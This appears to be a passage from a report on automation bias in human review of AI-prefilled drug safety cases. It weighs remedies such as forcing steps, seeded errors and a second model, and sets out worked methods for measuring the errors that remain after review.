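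Wrong recommendations still affected the Pakistani doctors described earlier, despite their 20-hour AI course. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on clinical diagnosis in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching people about bias beforehand. The later trial of 72 doctors, in which warning cues raised scores, fits this pattern. Case-processing software might show the cue "Check for an overnight stay" whenever a reviewer is about to confirm "non-serious". If the cue appears on every case, reviewers will probably learn to click past it, so it would be better to show it only when the source contains a word such as "ward".

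Practice with wrong AI output may be more effective than instruction. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of hospital care for severe infection, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and a pause whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. These are also recommendations rather than results.

### Accountability, rotation and shorter sessions

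A company can make reviewers accountable by recording who approved each field and discussing missed errors with them. The evidence that this keeps them checking is indirect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias than the other six. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies, often online workers paid by the task, had no incentive to check properly.

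Experts also know more than online workers, so their knowledge, rather than accountability, may have protected them. Money alone may do little, as with the bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment. Accountability can also make people more likely to follow the software, as with the radiologists who said they would follow up a doubtful AI finding for legal reasons. A company that blames reviewers only when they overrule a correct suggestion will teach them not to overrule the software.

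Rotation means moving reviewers to another task before their attention drifts, for example after an hour of confirming labels. It takes little to set up and could plausibly help, because Dewis and colleagues attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. But their experiment did not test breaks or changes of task, and there is no good basis for choosing one hour over two.

Shorter sessions help only if the company also lowers the daily quota, since otherwise reviewers have to work faster. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made the effect of wrong advice larger but not more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues caution that they may have had too few cases to detect a change in frequency.

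### A second model that flags disagreement

A company could run a second model on every case and alert the reviewer when the two models' outputs differ. CIOMS suggests running an independent model in parallel, either once or continuously, and calls this AI-assisted human oversight. It gives no evidence of how reviewers respond to the alerts.

Suppose two models each get seriousness wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and both are wrong in 250 of the same cases. The models disagree on 500 cases, and the first model is wrong in half of them. A reviewer who opens a flagged case therefore has an even chance of finding an error, which should make it much easier to stay alert than when one case in twenty is wrong. The 250 cases that both models get wrong are not flagged, and reviewers may check them less carefully than before because the models agree.

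Wu and colleagues argue that companies must decide in advance how to handle disagreements between a model and a human assessor. The same applies when two models disagree. If the screen shows "non-serious" from one model and "serious" from the other, the reviewer has to go back to the email, but if the screen also labels the second model as more accurate, the reviewer may just follow that model.

### Seeded errors

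A seeded error is a known mistake that the company deliberately places in the review queue. Here the aim is to keep reviewers expecting mistakes, though seeded errors can also measure how many errors reviewers catch. If a reviewer checks 50 "non-serious" labels a day and one in a thousand is wrong, a real error comes up about once a month. Adding one seeded case a day raises the share of wrong labels from 0.1% to about 2% and adds 2% to the reviewer's workload.

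The model for this is airport security, where software projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the threat was false. In the baggage experiment described earlier, people missed far fewer targets when targets were common, which is a good reason to expect projected threats to sustain attention. But that experiment varied how common the targets were and did not add false threats to real work, so it did not measure the effect of projected threats. Airports can count how many projected weapons their screeners find but not how many real ones they miss, so better scores on the projected images do not prove that screeners pay more attention to real weapons.

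In the closest test on pre-filled fields, the greenhouse gas experiment, there was no measured benefit from showing reviewers three wrong figures at the start. Inserting errors regularly, with feedback after each one, might work better than putting them all at the start.

The seeded errors should include serious cases marked non-serious, because finding common errors may not keep reviewers alert to rare errors of a different kind. CIOMS suggests injecting "simulated false positive outputs" in a training environment, such as a side effect that the source never mentions. Training should also include simulated omissions, because they are harder to notice and practice with false positives does not prepare reviewers for them.

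In a training environment, a missed error has no consequences, but reviewers know they are in training and may check more carefully than usual. Seeding the live queue avoids that problem but creates a more serious one, because the live system sends finished cases to regulators. A company that seeds 20 invented cases a day creates about 5,000 a year. The patients in them don't exist, so the cases must never leave the company, even after reviewers correct them. If an automatic block fails once in a thousand times, about five false reports a year reach the regulator, where an analyst could count them towards a signal until the company withdraws them.

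A second block with the same failure rate would make such an accident very unlikely, but only if it works independently of the first. For example, the sending program could reject any case with a hidden test marker, and a separate program could compare every outgoing case with a list of seeded case numbers. If both relied on the marker, a case missing the marker would pass both. Someone should check each day that the number of cases withdrawn equals the number seeded. Seeded cases should also stay out of the database that analysts search.

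Planting errors in real, open cases is even riskier, because a reviewer who misses a planted "non-serious" label could delay a genuine report. It is safer to reuse closed cases under new numbers, with the same blocks on submission, since submitting one again would create a duplicate.

### What changes behaviour and what changes only trust

The table ranks the remedies by how strongly the evidence supports them as a way to reduce acceptance of wrong advice.

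| Rank | Remedy | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answering first and other forcing steps | Clear reductions in two randomised studies, no clear benefit in two others |
| 2 | Warnings at the moment of decision | Better scores in one trial of doctors |
| 3 | Source links and highlights | Fewer wrong answers accepted in one experiment, more in another |
| 4 | Explanations | Useful mainly when checking is easy, and otherwise often harmful |
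| 5 | Displayed confidence | No significant difference in one experiment |
| 6 | Seeded errors | Indirect support from visual search, no benefit in the closest test |
| 7 | Training, accountability, rotation, a second model | Plausible, but with little or no direct testing |

Explanations are the clearest example of a remedy that raises people's ratings of the software without improving their performance. In the experiment on factual questions, adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised ratings of how well the AI had justified it from 2.8 to 5.5 out of 7, while the share of people who got the question right fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. Source links improved behaviour, but they also made people more confident when the AI was wrong, even though about two-thirds of people's answers in those cases were still incorrect.

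Screens with forcing steps, by contrast, seemed more complex to participants in the meal experiment than screens that showed the AI's suggestion immediately. Across the experiment, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system better did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses a screen by surveying reviewers' satisfaction could therefore easily end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

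## Measuring the errors left after review

To choose screens by results instead of popularity, a company needs to know how many errors remain in its finished cases. Quality control counts only the errors that someone found, and staff normally correct those before submission.

A drop in the number of errors reviewers find, like a drop in the edit rate, can mean either that the software is making fewer errors or that reviewers are missing more. If the software makes 200 errors in each of two quarters, and reviewers find 140 in the first and 100 in the second, the quality report shows 29% fewer errors. But the number left in the database rises from 60 to 100.

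Wu and colleagues distinguish technical validation, which scores software on set tasks, from workflow validation, which examines how the software's output affects reviewers' decisions. Only workflow validation can measure the errors left after review, because testing the software alone doesn't measure how many of its errors reviewers catch.

### What to count

Suppose a company rechecks 200 finished cases, each with 70 fields, against the source documents. It finds 42 wrong fields in 30 of the cases. The company treats five fields in each case as critical: seriousness, the suspect drug, its start date, the main event's code and the date that event began. Four of the errors are in critical fields, each in a different case.

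| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per field | 42 / 14,000 | 0.3% |
| Cases with at least one error | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Errors per critical field | 4 / 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Cases with a critical error | 4 / 200 | 2% |

These rows don't include missing events, such as the rash in the nurse's email, so the company has to count them separately, as a share of the events in the sources. If the 200 sources mention 320 events and the finished cases contain 304 of them, 5% are missing.

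In a cancer trial called ICON6, the error rate depended heavily on the choice of denominator. Monitors spent 594 working days at the trial's 63 sites comparing its data with patients' records. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, a quality check still found 36 errors in 7,686 key data points, or 0.47%. But 30 of those errors concerned the reporting of the 571 serious adverse events, or about one error for every 19 events.

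A company could weight errors by consequence using the ratio from the routing example, with one point for an ordinary error and 20 for a serious case marked non-serious. A quarter with 40 ordinary errors would score 40. If the next quarter had 25 errors, including two missed serious cases, it would score 63. The estimated harm would have risen by more than half, even though the number of errors fell by more than a third. The weights are a matter of judgement, and managers should fix them before they see any results. They should also report missed serious cases separately, because a drop in minor errors could offset them in the combined score.

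Calculating the detection rate and the false-correction rate, which determine residual error in the formula given earlier, also requires knowing what the software originally proposed. Suppose the software got 140 of the 14,000 fields wrong and reviewers corrected 105 of them, a detection rate of 75%. Reviewers also changed 7 of the 13,860 correct fields into wrong ones, a false-correction rate of 0.05%. The 35 missed errors and the 7 new ones make up the 42 errors in the finished cases. If a reviewer replaces one wrong code with another, the error counts as missed.

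### Targets that others have set

Clinical trials typically require fewer than 50 errors per 10,000 fields, according to *Measuring the Quality of Observational Study Data*, an audit of an HIV research network. A drug safety company that used this limit would accept about one wrong field in every three cases. The key data in ICON6 met the limit, with 47 errors per 10,000, despite the problems with serious events.

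The measured error rate also depends on what the checker compares the data with. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* reviewed published audits of medical research databases. Audits that compared the database with the study's own data forms found an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields, while those that compared it with original documents, such as medical records, found an average of 976. The two averages come from different studies, and most in the second group covered patient registries, so the comparison method may not explain the whole gap. But checking against a form cannot reveal a mistake made in filling it in, so reviewers have to check a safety case against the original report, such as a nurse's email.

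A hospital team developed the AQUA-12 score to rate whether an adverse drug reaction report contains the information needed to judge causality. *Development and application of Adverse drug reactions reports QUality Algorithm (AQUA-12) score* classed 18 of 70 reports as low-quality because they scored below 10. The score measures what reporters supply, not how the company processes it, so a company could still mark an excellent report as non-serious by mistake.

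Celgene set the 4% error tolerance described earlier for approving software, and the 15- and 90-day legal deadlines are for speed. None of these is a limit on errors in finished cases, so a company that uses one for that purpose has to show that it suits the harm those errors could cause.

### Blind re-review

The most direct way to find errors left after review is to process a random sample of finished cases again. The company gives a second reviewer the source documents and a blank form, but not the software's output or the first reviewer's answers. As in double data entry, a program lists the differences between the two versions, and a third person resolves them using the source documents. Here, the third person does not know which version came from which reviewer.

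Hiding the earlier answers matters because someone who starts from the finished case is only checking another pre-filled form.

It also helps if the colleague comes from another team. In an HIV research network in Latin America and the Caribbean, clinic staff and visiting auditors separately checked the same 8,919 entries from 65 patients. *Self-audits as alternatives to travel-audits for improving data quality* reports that staff judged 93% of the entries correct and the visitors 92%. But the visitors found the date of death wrong in 4 of 12 records, while the staff found none wrong. Twelve records is a very small sample, and the visitors were not necessarily the better judges. They could not find 3.0% of the values in the charts, compared with 1.0% for staff, who may have known better where to look. A blind re-reviewer likewise needs every document in the case, including notes of phone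 calls, or they will report errors that do not exist.

Blind re-review can find kinds of error that nobody expected, including omissions, but it is slow. At the 26 minutes per case assumed earlier for manual entry, 200 cases take 87 hours, not counting the time to resolve differences. The sample may also contain few of the errors that matter most. Suppose the software got seriousness wrong in ten of the 200 cases and reviewers corrected seven. The detection rate for seriousness errors is then 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. At the same error rate, finding 50 such errors would take about 1,000 cases and more than 430 hours.

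### Seeded errors

The company can seed as many examples of a rare error as it needs, using the safeguards against accidental submission described earlier. If it places 50 seeded errors in the queue and reviewers catch 35, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%.

If reviewers corrected 140 natural errors (those the software made itself) in the same period, the estimated number of natural errors is

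140 / 0.70 = 200

This leaves 60 errors uncorrected. Because the detection rate is uncertain, the data are compatible with about 33 to 110 remaining errors. The estimate also assumes that all 140 changes corrected genuine errors. If 30 of them only changed wording, the estimated total falls to 157 errors, with 47 left uncorrected.

All this assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to find as the natural ones. Online workers in the greenhouse gas experiment caught far more typing mistakes than figures that broke a definition, so a company could greatly change its measured detection rate by choosing which errors to seed. The next table splits the same invented totals by difficulty.

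| Type of error | Seeds caught | Natural errors corrected | Estimated total | Estimated left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slips, such as a swapped digit | 23 of 25 (92%) | 40 | 43 | 3 |
| Wrong judgements and omissions | 12 of 25 (48%) | 100 | 208 | 108 |
| Both types combined | 35 of 50 (70%) | 140 | 200 | 60 |

Estimating the two types of error separately gives about 110 errors left after review, nearly twice the combined estimate. The combined estimate is lower because simple slips made up half of the seeded errors but only a minority of the natural ones.

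Seeds copied from the log of past corrections include too many easy errors, because reviewers caught every error in that log. Errors found only in blind re-review include too many hard ones. A fairer source is all the machine errors in a blind sample, whether or not the first reviewer corrected them.

Even realistic seeded errors may make the detection rate look too high. Seeding makes errors more common, and people find common targets more easily. Reviewers may also recognise a seeded error because the patient's details look invented, or warn one another that a test is under way. It is therefore safer to treat the measured rate as an upper estimate.

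Seeded cases can measure false corrections without extra work, since the company knows the right answer to every field. Suppose 50 cases have one planted error each and 3,450 correct fields in total. If reviewers wrongly change seven of the correct fields, the false-correction rate is 0.2%. The results are much less useful for judging individuals. If ten reviewers share the 50 cases equally, each sees only five planted errors, and the difference between catching three and catching four could easily be luck.

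### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Another method needs no planted errors. Two people independently check the same cases, and the overlap between the errors they find indicates how many both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If that is the second reviewer's detection rate for all errors, the 30 they found are 60% of the total:

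total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the reviewers found 46 different errors (40 + 30 − 24), so about four of the estimated 50 remain. The result is sensitive to the overlap. If they had shared 20 errors instead of 24, the estimated total would be 60, with 10 unfound.

The formula assumes that an error missed by one reviewer is no more likely to be missed by the other. This assumption fails when both see the same software suggestion. Suppose there are 100 errors. In 50 of them the software's answer looks odd, and one reviewer finds 40 of these while the other finds 30, with 24 found by both. In the other 50 the answer looks so plausible that both reviewers accept it every time. The counts are the same as before, so the formula still gives a total of 50 errors with four unfound, when 54 are actually unfound.

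In a milder case, the first reviewer finds 10 of the 50 plausible errors, the second finds 5, and one is shared. In total, the first has now found 50 errors and the second 35, with 25 in common, so the estimate is 70 errors instead of 100. The company would expect 10 unfound errors when there are 40. Having one reviewer work from a blank form reduces this problem, although a badly scanned letter could still mislead both. But if one reviewer concentrates on dates and the other on codes, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high.

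The formula also works only if both reviewers agree on what counts as an error. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a study outside drug safety in which two people judged 53 data fields that software had derived from published reports on sarcoma, a type of cancer. The first person rejected 5 as incorrect. The second rejected 23, including the same 5. The formula gives a total of 23, with none left to find, but reviewers cannot tell from it whether the first person missed 18 faults or the second was too strict. When the same people judged whether the fields were clear, one rejected 14 and the other 3, with no overlap, so the formula would divide by zero. A third person should therefore decide which findings are real errors before anyone calculates a total.

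### Traces after submission

Some errors are found after the company has submitted the case. Records of these errors are easy to collect and come from real cases, but they include only the errors that someone noticed.

| Trace | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amended cases | Errors that staff notice when new information arrives | Cases that nobody reopens |
| Late reports | Serious cases that missed the 15-day deadline | Serious cases still marked non-serious |
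| Queries from partner companies | Contradictions within the finished record | Events that were in the source but not in the record |
| Inspection findings | Faults in procedures and in the cases inspectors choose | Most individual cases |

The count of late reports is the most misleading measure, because it misses reports that are late due to an undiscovered error. If the nurse's case keeps its wrong "non-serious" label and goes out on 31 May, the system records it as on time because it met the 90-day deadline. The case is counted as late only if somebody discovers the error. A rise in late reports after a company improves its checking may therefore be a good sign.

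Many amendments add new information without correcting anything, so amendments need to be sorted by cause. The number of amendments also depends on how often staff have a reason to reopen a case. Suppose 100 finished cases contain an error, follow-up information arrives for 20 of them, and the person entering it notices the old error in five. If the company sends fewer follow-up letters and gets replies for only ten of the cases, it will probably make two or three corrections instead of five, even though reviewers are no more accurate.

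Traces are still useful as a check on the other methods. If an inspector finds a type of error that the company has never seeded, the company's detection rate does not cover that type.

### When the answer key is wrong

Every method except the downstream traces compares cases with a reference standard, and people make mistakes in that too. Suppose finished cases have errors in 1% of fields, and a re-reviewer independently gets 2% wrong. If the company treats the re-reviewer as always right, it will measure an error rate of about 3%. Checking every disagreement against the source removes most of these false errors, but it doesn't catch errors that both people made.

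Some judgements may have no right answer. The 61% agreement on causality that Wu and colleagues cite comes from *Development of an automated assessment tool for MedWatch reports* (Han, Ball and colleagues, 2017). Three FDA safety evaluators, trained to score consistently, assessed 326 reports. All three agreed on 61% of the reports when the answers were grouped into two classes (at least possibly caused by the drug, or unlikely or impossible to assess). On the full seven-category scale, all three agreed on only 37.4%, though at least two agreed on 92.6%. The majority's answer became the standard, and a fourth evaluator decided when all three differed.

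In the two-class version, pairs of evaluators agreed on about 74% of reports on average, counting the one pair in three that still agrees when the evaluators split two to one. Software that agreed with one evaluator 74% of the time would agree with that person about as often as a colleague would.

The majority can also be wrong. If each report had a correct answer, and each evaluator independently had the same chance of giving it, 61% full agreement would mean each was right about 85% of the time. The majority would then be wrong on about 6% of reports, and a perfect model scored against it would get only about 94%. Assuming independence probably understates the majority's error rate, because a report that confuses one evaluator is likely to confuse the others.

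Assessors still disagree about causality when they use a structured questionnaire. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool*, seven assessors used one on 37 published reaction reports. Agreement between pairs ranged from 57% to 97%, with an overall kappa of 0.43, about midway between chance and perfect agreement. A company should therefore report how often assessors disagree about causality rather than count every difference as an error. CIOMS points out that several MedDRA terms may also be acceptable for the same words, so the answer key should list all of them. Hospital admission and dates rarely need such allowances.

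If an answer key is made of cases that reviewers approved after seeing the software's suggestions, it inflates the software's score and can make a worse model look better. Suppose the software gets 120 of 1,000 event codes wrong, and reviewers correct 37 of them and make no false corrections. The other 83 wrong codes enter the answer key as correct.

| Model | True accuracy | Score against the approved codes |
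|---|---|---|
| Existing software | 88.0% | 96.3% |
| A new model that makes no errors | 100% | 91.7% |

The company would keep the worse model because the approved codes still contain the errors that reviewers missed. The perfect model is marked wrong on each of those errors, while the existing software is marked wrong only where reviewers corrected it. The more errors reviewers miss, the higher the existing software scores. This effect may partly explain why GPT-4 scored higher in the vaccination experiment once people had seen its labels.

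CIOMS recommends that the people who label test cases preferably not know what the model being tested proposed. It also advises checking old human labels against current definitions before reusing them. Cases that predate the software are free of its influence, but they may follow outdated coding rules or lack new drugs. Using a language model to grade another model's narratives can introduce a similar circularity. CIOMS says the grader should ideally be a different model, and people usually have to calibrate it.

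### Rare errors and enriched test sets

To test a program that searches finished cases for serious ones marked non-serious, a company needs examples of an error it rarely sees. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, examined this difficulty in three drug safety tasks: finding reports about pregnancy, detecting duplicates and removing people's names from text. They warn that when the target is rare, a program can be highly accurate but have limited practical value. If 100 of 10,000 "non-serious" labels are wrong, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

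One pitfall they identify is testing on an unrealistic balance of cases. Suppose the search program flags 90% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones, and the company tests it on an enriched set with 500 of each.

| | Enriched test set | Live cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 500 | 100 |
| Right labels | 500 | 9,900 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Right labels flagged | 25 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |

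The program behaves the same way in both columns, but in live use about 85% of its flags are false alarms. Reviewers who expected nearly every flag to be right may soon start to ignore them.

The other pitfall is having too few difficult examples, which makes measured recall too high. Suppose the company found its 500 wrong labels by searching for words such as "admitted". The program flags 90% of errors with such words but only 40% of errors without them, such as a case where the patient "was kept in until Thursday". If errors in live cases are split evenly between the two types, recall is 65%, not 90%. The program then finds 65 of the 100 wrong labels, and its precision falls to about 12%.

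Seeded errors are also an enriched test set, so seeds that are too easy distort the detection rate in the same way. Norén and colleagues propose a structured examination of individual cases alongside the statistics. CIOMS gives an example from name removal. A program that misses a full name after "Mr" has made an obvious mistake, but even an expert might be unable to tell whether "AF" is a person's initials or atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Similarly, a reviewer who overlooks "admitted overnight" is more worrying than one who misjudges "was seen at the hospital", although each counts as one error.

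### A minimum measurement plan

The plan below is for a company with 6,000 cases a month, where reviewers see the software's suggestions. The limits are examples, and each company would have to adjust them to its own risks.

| Quarterly measure | Method | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cases marked non-serious | Blind re-review of 300 random finished cases | One | Correct it and search for similar wording in other cases |
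| | | Two or more | Check every "non-serious" label against the source |
| Missing events | Same 300 cases | More than 5% of events in the sources | Have reviewers list the events before they see the software's list |
| Detection of wrong seriousness labels | 25 seeded errors | Fewer than 20 caught | Have reviewers judge seriousness before they see the label |
| False corrections | Correct fields in the seeded cases | More than 0.5% | Find out which fields, and whether reviewers distrust the software or misunderstand a rule |
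| Edits by field | System log | Rate rises or falls by half | Bring the next re-review and seeding forward |
| Errors found after submission | Amendments, queries and inspections | Any type of error not yet seeded | Add it to the seeds |

The limits allow for chance. A sample of 300 will contain two or more missed serious cases in about 4% of quarters if the rate among finished cases is one in 1,000, and in about 80% if it is one in 100. Reviewers who detect 90% of wrong seriousness labels have about a 3% chance of catching fewer than 20 of 25 seeds, compared with about 81% for those who detect 70%. The edit rate triggers only more measurement, because it is ambiguous on its own.

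Blind re-review takes about 130 hours a quarter, and review of the seeded cases takes about 10. Together they take roughly 2% of the time the company spends on its 18,000 cases, although preparing seeds and settling differences would add to this. For a company with 300 cases a month, 300 blind re-reviews a quarter would take about 40% of its processing time. It could do 75 a quarter and combine the results over a year, but it would learn of a problem much later.

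After any of these actions, the company should measure again. *Successful Implementation of a Multicountry Clinical Surveillance and Data Collection System* describes how researchers did this on a small budget when compiling patient records from Ebola treatment units in West Africa. For each unit, they usually checked the records of 19 randomly chosen patients with Ebola and 19 without it against the original charts. When they found many discrepancies, they re-entered the admission data for all patients and the daily treatment data only for those with Ebola. They then drew a new sample and repeated the audit.
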